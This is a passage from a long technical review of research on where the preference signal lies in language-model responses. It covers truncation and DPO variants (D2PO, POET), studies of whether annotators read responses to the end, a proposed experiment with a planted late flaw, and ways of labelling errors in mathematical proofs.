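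With 805 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is roughly 1.5 points, so the first three truncated results are indistinguishable from the full one. But training on full data had improved the model by only about 3.5 points, so there was little improvement to lose, and at 25 per cent all of it was gone.

In another test, Qi and colleagues cut the Skywork responses being judged to their openings, then used the DPO score, the log-ratio between a trained model and its reference model, to pick the better of each pair. Agreement with the labels was already high for short openings and rose as the openings got longer. This test is much closer to measuring prefix accuracy, and its result agrees with the high midpoint accuracy that Nikulkov's temporally coherent models reached on Skywork in 2026. This result, too, pools every kind of writing in the dataset.

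### KL divergence along the response

Qi and colleagues also looked at where in a response DPO changes a model's behaviour. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL}_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{DPO}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

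The divergence between two models is zero when they give every possible next token the same probability. For a Llama 3 model and its reference model, the divergence was high over the first tokens and fell steeply as the response went on. Shao and colleagues saw the same decline in three other pairs of models.

Part of this decline would happen wherever the preference signal was, because once the DPO model has written a few sentences, both models are continuing the same text, which narrows what either is likely to write next. KL divergence also measures the size of a change in probabilities, which can be very different from its importance. Suppose the DPO model opens with a heading 99 per cent of the time and the reference model 5 per cent of the time. Treated as a two-way choice, this gives a divergence of about 2.9. If the deciding digit in a calculation is right 90 per cent of the time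 under DPO and 60 per cent under the reference, the divergence is only about 0.23, although the digit matters far more.

In the last experiment, Qi and colleagues switched models partway through a response. The DPO model generated the first $t$ tokens, and the reference model generated the rest. In a variant, the DPO model generated a token only where the divergence exceeded a threshold. For comparison, they also blended the two models' probabilities at every token. They scored responses to 1,000 instructions with a separate reward model and plotted the average score against the total divergence from the reference. Both switching methods scored higher than blending at the same divergence.

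This is good evidence that a better opening leads to a better response, as Wang and colleagues also found when a strong model wrote the first few tokens for a weaker one. It is weaker evidence about what annotators responded to. The instructions came from Alpaca and UltraFeedback, both general-purpose, and a good first paragraph may help much less with a proof whose difficulty lies in its last step.

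### Responses that people wrote

Early differences may matter in these datasets only because language models, which generate each token from the previous ones, wrote most of the responses. Qi and colleagues checked this with the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which pairs human-written comments on the same Reddit post and infers the preference from readers' votes.

Reward models trained on whole SHP comments scored 70.1 per cent overall on RewardBench. The score was 70.6 when the comments were cut to half length, 69.9 at 40 per cent, 68.8 at 33 per cent and 67.1 at 25 per cent. The DPO score still predicted the preferred comment well when computed from only the opening. So tolerance of truncation doesn't depend on the training responses being machine-written. Qi and colleagues go further and suggest that the early signal is probably inherent in how responses are structured.

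People on Reddit can vote after reading two lines, so readers stopping early could also explain the result. SHP also provides little evidence about reasoning. The Reasoning score was 56.2 per cent on full data, so close to guessing that it had little room to fall, and between 54.4 and 55.9 after the cuts.

### Giving earlier tokens more weight

Instead of discarding the later tokens, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, reduced their influence gradually. Their method, D2PO, multiplies each token's term in the DPO loss by a factor that shrinks with its position:

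$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T_w} \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t \mid x, y_w^{<t})} - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l} \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t \mid x, y_l^{<t})}\right)$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the final positions in the preferred and rejected responses. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO. With $\gamma$ at 0.98, a value that worked well across models, the weight is about 0.13 at position 100 and below 0.02 at position 200. For long responses, this weighting is close to a cut at a fixed number of tokens.

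On pairs sampled from the model being trained, D2PO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 5.9 to 8.8 points above DPO's. Some of that advantage may not come from position. By default, Shao and colleagues count positions from the start of the prompt, so after a 100-token prompt even the first token of the response has a weight of 0.13. This has the same effect as lowering $\beta$ for the whole response, and lowering $\beta$ helped ordinary DPO too. Against DPO with $\beta$ at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the advantage was only 2.7 to 4.8 points. With Gemma 2, a version that dropped the later tokens entirely scored 54.7, compared with 53.4 for DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 and 59.7 for D2PO's gradual decay.

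The maths scores come from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 78.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 |
| | MATH | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 87.4 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| | MATH | 19.4 | 19.4 | 21.2 |

D2PO was slightly ahead of DPO in every row, though Llama 3 still scored 6.5 points lower on GSM8K than before training. But the training pairs were answers to UltraFeedback's general prompts, so the scores suggest only that emphasising the openings of general responses did no extra damage to mathematical ability. Testing whether the approach suits pairs of mathematical solutions would require training on them.

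Shao and colleagues also tried favouring later tokens by setting $\gamma$ slightly above 1. At 1.01, with pairs sampled from the model, the length-controlled win rate for Llama 3 was 38.3, compared with 47.6 for DPO. For Gemma 2 it was 48.1 against 53.4, and for Mistral-NeMo 48.1 against 53.3. On UltraFeedback's original responses, the win rate fell by less than two points. At 1.02, training collapsed in several runs.

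They took this as a sign that early tokens are crucial, but setting $\gamma$ above 1 makes the weights much larger as well as shifting emphasis to later tokens. At position 500, the weight is about 145 for $\gamma = 1.01$ and about 20,000 for $\gamma = 1.02$, which could destabilise training even if every token were equally informative. Reversing the original weights, so that the last token has a weight of 1 and earlier ones have less, would be a fairer test. Shao and colleagues also report no maths scores for $\gamma$ above 1, though maths is where favouring late tokens might have helped.

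### Cutting both responses to the same length

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler cut, called POET, in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. POET truncates the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one.

They support the method with a theorem about an idealised preference between openings. This preference counts the reward an opening has earned so far plus the expected reward from continuing it in the best possible way. If $R_w(k)$ and $R_l(k)$ are the DPO scores of the first $k$ tokens, the terms for the future cancel and the probability becomes

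$$P(y_{w,\le k} \succ y_{l,\le k}) = \sigma\big(R_w(k) - R_l(k)\big)$$

In theory, applying the usual DPO formula to openings leads to the same best model as training on whole responses, but only if the labels compare openings by how well they could still turn out. Real labels compare finished responses. For example, if two proofs are equally good until one goes wrong in its last step, the best continuation would complete either opening correctly, so the openings should tie. The shortened dataset still records a win for the opening of the correct proof.

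Xiao and colleagues tested how often cutting responses in their data changes which one is preferred. They had a model write a new ending for each shortened response and used the reward model ArmoRM to compare the result with the shorter response. The original order held in 91.4 to 98.5 per cent of pairs, depending on the setting. They also took openings of various lengths from 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and generated new endings for them. The average gap in quality appeared early and grew more and more slowly. This is better evidence for an early signal in UltraFeedback than a reward model's score after truncation, because the new endings replaced the original ones. It still depends on ArmoRM's scores and on one collection of mostly general prompts.

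With Mistral 7B, POET nearly doubled DPO's length-controlled win rate, from 12.9 to 24.7. Other experiments on the same model help explain why. Xiao and colleagues compared cutting each response to a share of its own length, as Qi and colleagues had done, with first making the two responses equal in length. They ran the same comparison with SimPO, a method related to DPO that averages over tokens and needs no reference model.

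| Method | How they cut the responses | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Share of each response's own length | 14.1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 12.9 |
| DPO | Equal lengths, then a share | 23.5 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| SimPO | Share of each response's own length | 12.5 | 17.0 | 11.9 | 20.0 |
| SimPO | Equal lengths, then a share | 19.9 | 26.1 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

The rows for cuts relative to each response's own length partly repeat the DPO experiment in *Shallow Preference Signals*, with a different model and dataset. DPO again tolerated the cuts and even improved, but SimPO got worse at every cut, so tolerance of truncation depends on the training method as well as the data.

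For DPO, equalising the lengths mattered much more than keeping the opening. Xiao and colleagues also tested SamPO, which calculates the loss from equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens in the two responses. It scored 22.4, achieving about four-fifths of POET's improvement over DPO without favouring early tokens. Much of the apparent benefit of openings may therefore come from removing the length difference. With SimPO, however, SamPO gave no improvement (19.6) while POET raised the score to 24.2, so keeping the opening may have helped there beyond equalising the lengths.

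The evidence for an early signal is strongest in safety training, where the preferred response is often an immediate refusal. Xiao and colleagues trained models on pairs labelled for safety and tested them on 500 harmful requests. POET raised the share of safe responses from 45.2 to 82.1 per cent for Mistral 7B and from 78.3 to 87.3 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

The gains were less consistent on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, POET lowered the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 Instruct model from 36.3 to 29.1 per cent. The model's responses were also about a fifth shorter on AlpacaEval 2, and the Arena-Hard score doesn't adjust for length, so the drop may partly reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers. GSM8K scores rose in six of eight comparisons and fell by 2 to 2.5 points in the other two. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that POET may be unsuitable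 when the deciding signal is near the end of a response, as in mathematical reasoning.

### Better scores from shallower training

Qi and colleagues warn that training on shortened responses may raise benchmark scores while moving models further from what people value, and they don't recommend truncation as a way to improve models. The concern is reasonable, because a model trained only on openings gets no direct feedback about endings. A benchmark can miss the damage if its judge responds mainly to style, or if most of its pairs already differ in the first paragraph.

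Repeating the cuts on a harder benchmark would show whether a small loss on easy pairs becomes a large one on difficult pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench with new human-written prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it on average. But the responses in a difficult pair don't necessarily differ late, so the test would also need pairs with an error planted late in one response. A reward model trained on whole responses should do better on those pairs than one trained on openings, provided that the people who labelled the training data had noticed such errors.

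## Whether annotators read to the end

High prefix accuracy and tolerance of truncation could both result from annotators not reading to the end, rather than from early differences between the responses. The Reddit votes in SHP have the same ambiguity.

The early signal probably doesn't come only from people who stopped reading. GPT-4 had both responses in full when it supplied UltraFeedback's preferences, yet Nikulkov's midpoint scores retained more of the above-chance accuracy there than on HH-RLHF, where people chose. This evidence isn't conclusive, because automated judges may have placement biases of their own.

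### Recording what annotators uncover

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, released in November 2025, Karin de Langis and colleagues at the University of Minnesota blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs and had annotators reveal it by moving the mouse. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs. Three people judged each pair. The researchers told annotators to read the dialogue and both responses carefully.

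Annotators covered 55 per cent of the words in the responses, counting a word as covered if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. This is poor evidence that they gave up halfway, because readers normally pass over many short or predictable words. The same annotators covered only 59 per cent of the words in the prompts. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people reading much shorter responses in a laboratory and found that the readers' eyes never paused on about half the words.

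The position of the skipped words is better evidence of whether annotators read to the end. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response and skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. They skipped an average of 21.71 words in rejected responses and 15.63 in chosen ones. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the rejected responses were slightly shorter (130 words on average, against 142).

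The paper gives those two means in words but doesn't define a skipped word. They can't include every word below the 160-millisecond threshold, because with coverage of 55 per cent and responses of roughly 140 words, about 60 words per response would fall below it. The means may count only words that the mouse never touched, or use some other rule. It's safe to cite the direction of the difference, but not to say that annotators leave only 16 to 22 words unread.

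De Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it. Some of the difference in skipping could also arise after the decision. Annotators reread part of the material in 54 per cent of trials, and they returned more often to the chosen response (38.4 per cent) than to the rejected one (25.4 per cent). Of those who reread anything, 74 per cent returned to their chosen response last. If the skip counts cover the whole trial, as the coverage figures do, a final check of the chosen response would lower its skip count even though the annotator had already decided.

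Coverage was almost the same among annotators who agreed with each other (58 per cent) and those who disagreed (57 per cent), and de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm label quality. But agreement is a weak test of quality, because two annotators who both stop after the first paragraph have seen the same text and may well agree, whatever the last paragraph contains.

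Annotators who agreed reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, against 315). The difficulty of the pair, rather than careful review, could explain all of this, because people can confirm an easy choice with one look but go back and forth over a close one. Agreement was low overall. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25, and the new annotators matched the dataset's original label only 59 per cent of the time.

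The interface may have changed how people read. Several people in a pilot complained that uncovering text with the mouse slowed them down, which could encourage skipping. The instruction to read carefully would reduce skipping, and dropping the 1.9 per cent of trials in which people read less than a tenth of the words would reduce the amount of skipping measured. The sample also left out the longest tenth of items, and no response exceeded 338 words. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about proofs, large programs or long reports, and reports in particular need their own reading protocol.

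### People read further into what they like

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied reading without blurring the text. They recruited 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who asked chatbots their own questions on topics they chose. In the comparison task, workers saw two responses side by side while the researchers used a webcam to estimate where they were looking and logged their mouse activity.

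On average, people gave the early part of a response more attention than the rest. They reached the end of short responses quickly and went back over what they had read. With longer responses, they progressed more slowly and spent more of their time near the start. Individuals varied widely, from those who read steadily to the end to those who barely read the response at all. Chang and colleagues had already filtered out workers who looked at too little of the text, so an unfiltered crowd would probably include more people who barely read.

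Reading behaviour also predicted the choice better than the text did. Across 695 comparisons, a classifier that used gaze and mouse movements identified the preferred response 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for models that used only the question and the responses. One useful feature was the furthest point a person reached in a response: the further they read, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off at both extremes.

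Chang and colleagues think that liking a response tends to make people finish it, rather than the ending winning them over. Length may also contribute, since people can read further into a longer response and often favour longer responses. Observing how far people choose to read can't separate these causes, so an experimenter has to assign how far each person reads.

In the laboratory data from Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, participants looked slightly longer at each word of the rejected responses and paused on the words slightly more often. "Rejected" is the original dataset's label, not the participant's own choice, so awkward or confusing prose may simply have taken longer to read. Participants saw one response at a time, averaging 58 words, rated each, and then chose between them. This layout may also encourage fuller reading, because there is no second response on the screen to jump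 to, but neither experiment compared it with showing both responses together.

### When the opening colours the rest

A person can read every word of a text and still judge it by its opening. Crooked Timber's *Evaluating students* (2012) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describing how he did this when marking exams. As a young professor, he marked all the essays in one student's booklet before moving to the next, and noticed that the marks within a booklet were suspiciously alike. If the first essay was good, he gave the student the benefit of the doubt when a later passage was vague.

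In *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, Gardiner (2004) tested the effect of error position in a real examination. He made two versions of each of 20 student essays, one with 16 language errors in the first half and three in the second, and the other the reverse. Copyists wrote them out by hand on official paper. In the summer of 1998, the organisers of a writing test for Georgia's public universities mixed them in with genuine scripts without the 88 raters knowing.

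On the test's four-point scale, the essays averaged 1.87 when most of the errors came early and 2.15 when most came late. Of the 60 ratings for each version, 5 were a 3 or 4 when the errors came early, compared with 17 when they came late. Four of the 20 essays failed in each version. Because both versions came from the same essay, this is good evidence that position affected the scores, but it doesn't show why. Examiners with a stack of scripts may have skimmed the second half, or they may have read it and been more lenient about the errors there.

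Gardiner's second experiment came closer to enforced reading. Twelve experienced raters saw each essay on a computer, one paragraph at a time, and had to score the text so far before the next paragraph appeared. Essays with late errors got significantly higher final scores in two of six comparisons, and the other four showed no significant difference. Averaged over all six, essays with late errors scored about 1.4 points higher on a 40-point scale, equivalent to 0.14 on the original scale, which is half the gap in the real examination.

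The second experiment is too weak to show that skipping caused the other half. It used different essays for different conditions, and the average scores for first paragraphs built to the same specification varied by almost six points, so the 1.4-point advantage could come from the choice of essays. Asking for a score after every paragraph may also have made raters reluctant to abandon their earlier scores. In a third experiment, the same raters judged portfolios of three essays and averaged their quality fairly accurately, so first impressions don't always dominate.

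Experts can also revise a first impression when shown that it was wrong. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 computer science researchers to review an invented paper. Half first saw its main results as a frozen image that showed almost no improvement over the baseline. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenters blamed a technical error, showed them the working animation with a much larger improvement, and let them revise their scores. The other half saw the animation from the start.

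The frozen image lowered the first scores for the paper's evaluation, as intended. After the correction, the difference disappeared. A randomly chosen overall score from the people who saw the animation first was no more likely to be the higher of the two than a revised score from the other group. The initial effect on overall scores was modest, so the experiment could have missed a small amount of anchoring. The correction was also impossible to overlook, whereas an annotator who meets a false statement in the last paragraph gets no such announcement. The result is therefore better evidence that people will revise their scores when an error is pointed out than that they will notice one themselves.

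Placement can affect opinion even when people can't stop early. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered experiment from September, showed 278 people an AI-generated summary of customer reviews and four individual reviews for each of four products. Some saw the summary first and others the reviews, and everyone rated the product after each step. On a five-point scale, the summary moved attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The individual reviews had a similar influence in either position, and when they contradicted the summary, people sided with the reviews.

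So late material can reverse the impression an opening makes, at least when it is specific and people trust it. Shoppers' opinions of a dog leash differ greatly from judgments of a research report, but the experiment is relevant to any response that begins with a summary. It also casts doubt on annotators' accounts of what decided their choice. The summary influenced participants' attitudes more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in fewer than 16 per cent.

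Older work on whether an explanation should come before or after the answer adds little. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people judged headlines and explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People ranked the two orders about equally for trustworthiness when the models had no examples of the user's earlier writing, and ranked the answer-first version higher when the models had such examples. The difference disappeared when people rated each response separately. The study recorded how people reacted to chatbots in 2024, and it measured trust in suggested headlines, which have no correct answer.

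### A test with a planted late flaw

To test whether annotators stop reading early, an experimenter can put something at the end that should change their minds. Suppose two chat replies explain how to remove limescale from a coffee machine, and most people prefer the first, which says near the end to rinse the tank with vinegar and water. The experimenter changes "water" to "bleach", which gives off toxic chlorine gas when mixed with vinegar. This edit doesn't affect the opening and barely changes the length.

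The experimenter randomly assigns annotators to read as they usually do or under a procedure that requires them to read everything, and shows each person only one version of the pair. Another group reads everything with the dangerous sentence moved to the beginning. That group's judgments show how much the flaw matters to people when its position isn't a disadvantage.

The table gives invented results for four simple cases. Each figure is the share of annotators who choose the first reply. For the sound version, that share is 80 per cent under both kinds of reading.

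| What annotators do | No flaw | Late flaw, usual reading | Late flaw, enforced reading | Early flaw, enforced reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the flaw | 80% | 74% | 42% | 40% |
| Read to the end and give the flaw full weight | 80% | 43% | 42% | 40% |
| Read to the end but let the opening outweigh it | 80% | 66% | 65% | 40% |
| Fail to recognise the flaw | 80% | 77% | 76% | 76% |

If annotators stop early, the reply loses 6 points for the late flaw under usual reading and 38 under enforced reading. The 32-point difference measures how much the unread text matters. If they already read to the end and give the flaw full weight, enforcement changes almost nothing, and high prefix accuracy in their ordinary labels more likely reflects real differences between the openings. If they give the opening more weight than the ending, enforcement doesn't increase the loss either, but moving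 the flaw earlier does. If even an early flaw has little effect, the annotators probably lack the knowledge to judge it or don't think it matters. Telling a few of them about the flaw afterwards would show which.

Real results will probably be a mixture. Suppose annotators preferred the reply 80 per cent of the time when it had no flaw, 70 per cent when the flaw came late and they read as usual, 55 per cent when the flaw came late and they had to read everything, and 40 per cent when the flaw came early. An early flaw would then lower the reply's share by 40 points, and a late flaw would lower it by 10 under usual reading. Enforced reading would add 15 points to the late flaw's effect, but the other 15 would still be missing even though the annotators had the whole text in front of them. A team with this result should change both how its annotators read and how they weigh what they find.

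The full design has five groups, because the sound version needs testing under both kinds of reading. With 400 labels in each group, 2,000 in total, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the 32-point difference would be about plus or minus 9 points if the labels were independent. Labels on the same pair aren't independent, so it's better to spread them over many pairs, with a few labels on each.

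The hardest part is making sure that annotators read to the end. Revealing one section at a time, with a minimum delay, ensures that the text is displayed but not that anyone reads it. De Langis and colleagues suggest comprehension questions about the later part of each response. The experimenter should announce these questions beforehand, ask them only after the annotator has chosen, and avoid asking about the flaw, since a question about bleach would give it away. Unlike in Gardiner's second experiment, annotators shouldn't give scores as they read. The group reading as usual should see ordinary, unblurred text.

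The analysis should also include everyone who gave a label, even those who failed the comprehension questions. Removing them only from the enforced group would leave its most careful members, who might have caught the flaw anyway. If more people abandon the task when they have to read everything, the groups are no longer comparable, so the experimenter should report how many people left each group and pay annotators for the extra time.

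## Collecting judgments on proofs and worked solutions

An annotator usually can't tell whether a proof works from the theorem at the top or the conclusion at the end. They have to judge every step in between, because a single bad step makes the proof invalid.

Suppose the prompt asks for a proof that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 24 for every odd whole number $n$. Two responses agree on every step except the fourth:

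1. $n^3 - n = (n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$.
2. These are three consecutive whole numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 3, and 3 divides the product.
3. Since $n$ is odd, $n-1$ and $n+1$ are both even.
4. *Valid proof:* They are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4, and together they give a factor of 8. *Flawed proof:* Each gives a factor of 2, which makes 4. Since both are even, there is another factor of 2, which makes 8.
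5. So 3 and 8 both divide the product. They have no common factor, so 24 divides it too.

The flawed proof counts the same factors twice. The product of two even numbers is guaranteed to be divisible only by 4. For example, 2 × 6 is 12, which is not divisible by 8. The valid proof derives the factor of 8 from the two even numbers being consecutive.

Testing values of $n$ doesn't expose the flaw, because the theorem is true. For $n$ = 3, 5 and 7, the expression is 24, 120 and 336, all multiples of 24. A judge who sees only the first three steps has to guess, and one who skips to the end finds two identical conclusions.

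### First-error labelling

Besides saying which solution is better, annotators can mark the first-error step, the earliest step at which a solution stops being valid. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains such labels for 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight models. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of harder competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

Zheng and colleagues first had to split the solutions into steps. Some models started a new paragraph after almost every line, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. The researchers removed the line breaks and asked a language model to insert new ones without changing the words. This reformatting altered the content of fewer than 0.5 per cent of solutions, and they dropped any whose final answer changed.

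Annotators had to find the earliest wrong step or report that there was none. A step could be wrong because of a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. This definition matters for the divisibility pair, where the flawed fourth step reaches the true claim that 8 divides $(n-1)(n+1)$. An annotator who checks only whether the claim is true will accept the step, so the guidelines should tell annotators to check whether it follows from what came before.

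Guidelines also need a rule for steps that build on an earlier mistake. If a solution finds $x = 2$ when the answer is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still not reach the right answer. ProcessBench leaves everything after the first error unlabelled. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had annotators label every step and count any step derived from a mistake as wrong. Under this rule, step 5 is wrong in the flawed proof and right in the valid one, although the words are the same. Either rule is workable, but mixing them would make the labels hard to interpret.

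Judging worked solutions is difficult even for experts. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics. The annotators still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three people labelled each solution, and if they disagreed, the team brought in one or two more until three agreed. The team discarded about 30 per cent of solutions for lack of agreement. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three annotators had all agreed on 67 per cent of those from GSM8K but only 48 per cent of those from Omni-MATH. The discarded solutions probably included many of the subtlest errors, so ProcessBench may be easier than an unfiltered collection.

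A reference solution may help more if it follows the same route as the response. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested this on six language models. Llama 3 70B found the first error in 42.5 per cent of faulty solutions to school-level problems without a reference, in 49.5 per cent with a reference solution, and in 61.3 per cent with a corrected version of the faulty solution. One model got worse with the corrected version, because it often failed to correct the mistake. It would be worth running a small pilot to see whether human annotators benefit in the same way.

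ProcessBench scores a judge by its accuracy on faulty solutions, $a_{\text{err}}$, where it must name the exact step, and its accuracy on correct ones, $a_{\text{ok}}$. The final score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}$$

A judge who accepts everything has an $a_{\text{ok}}$ of 100 per cent but scores zero overall.

Exact matching on step numbers can mark a judge wrong for miscounting even when it finds the error. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) describes a solution that gives sine and cosine the wrong signs in the fourth quadrant. GPT-4 described this mistake correctly but placed it in step 3, while the human label was step 2. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, so GPT-4 may simply have counted from 1. In the same study,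 GPT-5 named the right step in only 4.8 per cent of faulty GSM8K solutions, which is worse than picking one of about five steps at random. Different numbering would explain this better than an inability to find errors. To avoid the same problem, human annotators should click on the faulty step instead of typing its number.

### Where the first errors fall

In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors fall in steps 0 to 3 for GSM8K and MATH, where faulty solutions average five to seven steps, and in steps 1 to 5 for the two olympiad sets, where faulty solutions average about nine. First errors don't cluster near the end, as they would if the decisive flaw usually came late.

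Some of this clustering would occur even if every step were equally risky. If each step has the same probability $p$ of going wrong, the first error is at the $k$-th step with probability

$$p\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

This gets smaller as $k$ grows, because the first error can come at step $k$ only if all the earlier steps are correct. With nine steps and $p = 0.2$, 56 per cent of faulty solutions first go wrong in the first three steps. With $p = 0.05$, only 39 per cent do, which is close to an even spread. More reliable models should therefore make their first errors later on average. The ProcessBench solutions came from models available in 2024, so their error positions are a poor guide to where current models would go wrong.

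Pandit and colleagues used stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on recent olympiad problems. They report that errors tend to occur in the middle of solutions. But they counted every wrong step, including those that were wrong only because of an earlier mistake, so the first errors must have come sooner than that pattern suggests.

First-error positions also show how high prefix accuracy could be. Take pairs with one valid and one faulty solution, and a perfect checker who spots an error as soon as it appears and guesses if neither opening contains one. If $F(c)$ is the share of faulty solutions whose first error comes before cut $c$, the checker's prefix accuracy is

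$$A(c) = F(c) + \frac{1 - F(c)}{2} = \frac{1 + F(c)}{2}$$

Accuracy on full solutions is 100 per cent, so the retained share $R(c)$ is $F(c)$. In the example with $p = 0.2$, the first third of each solution is enough for 78 per cent accuracy.

That is a problem for the simplest version of the hypothesis, that prefix accuracy for proofs stays low until late in the text. Accuracy may well stay low that long for close pairs like the divisibility proofs, but probably not for solutions by a model that makes a mistake every few steps. ProcessBench includes the steps and the first-error label for each solution, so a planner can calculate $F(c)$ before paying for any new labels.

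### Early rejection after a few dozen tokens

Work on early rejection seems to provide more direct evidence against the hypothesis. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) used process reward models, which score a solution after each step, to decide which partial solutions a language model should continue. The correlation with later scores was about 0.78 for scores after 32 tokens and above 0.9 for scores after 64 tokens.

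However, those are the first 32 or 64 tokens of each step. At each step, the language model writes the beginning for several candidates, the process reward model scores them, and the program drops the weakest before the model finishes the step. With the divisibility proofs, the method could not distinguish between them until step 4. A decisive error can therefore occur in any step even when the correlation within steps is high.

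The later score also doesn't measure correctness, because it comes from the same process reward model at the end of the same step. If the model misses an error at both points, the earlier score can still predict the later one perfectly.

Shared text accounts for some of the correlation too. Cheshmi and colleagues give a toy model in which each token adds an independent random amount to the score. The correlation between the score after $\tau$ tokens and the score after all $L$ is then

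$$\rho = \sqrt{\tau / L}$$

In the toy model, the score halfway through a step has a correlation of 0.71 with the full-step score, although the first half contains no information about the second. With two real process reward models, the half-step scores explained 63 and 72 per cent of the variance in the full-step scores. These figures are equivalent to correlations of about 0.79 and 0.85, slightly higher than the toy model predicts.

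The experiments on final answers do measure correctness, with mixed results. With four candidates on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rejecting candidates after 32 tokens lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 46.2 to 39.6 per cent and that of Qwen2.5 3B from 51.7 to 45.9. Rejecting them after 128 tokens left Llama almost unchanged at 45.5 and raised Qwen to 55.2. Early rejection can save computation, but these results don't show that you can tell from the opening of a solution whether it is right. Cheshmi and colleagues warn that the method may discard the best candidate when its quality becomes apparent only later.

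### What labels cost and what they miss

The easiest label to collect for a worked solution is whether its final answer matches a known one. This label misses wrong steps in solutions that still reach the correct answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5 per cent for GSM8K, 18.8 per cent for MATH, 32.2 per cent for OlympiadBench and 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH.

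Stronger models have the same problem to different degrees. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found that requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer lowered accuracy by 8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and almost 30 per cent for OpenAI's o3. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, final-answer scores correlated at only 0.51 with human grades for the full proofs on the 40 questions that had both. Many proof problems, including the divisibility one, have no separate final answer to check.

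Labels for whole proofs take more work to collect, but a small team can still produce thousands. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it. In four weeks, the judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect, with short justifications. A language model's list of possible problems, without a verdict, made the later judging faster and, according to the judges, more accurate.

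Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 per cent of them. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, then

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

which gives an error rate of about 5 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because two judges can easily miss the same subtle error and then count as agreeing. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer guidelines would not have prevented them.

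Labelling every step is much slower. Annotating Hard2Verify's 200 solutions, which contain 1,860 steps, took more than 500 hours including three rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. But step labels can show how much of a flawed solution is correct. Annotators marked over half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps as correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

| Label | Cost | What it misses |
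|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Very low once someone has supplied the answer | Bad reasoning that reaches a right answer |
| Whole proof | About 390 proofs per judge in four weeks, on average | Where the proof fails |
| First error | Three to five experts per solution in ProcessBench | Any separate errors later on |
| Every step | About 2.5 hours per solution in Hard2Verify | Whether a valid proof is well explained |

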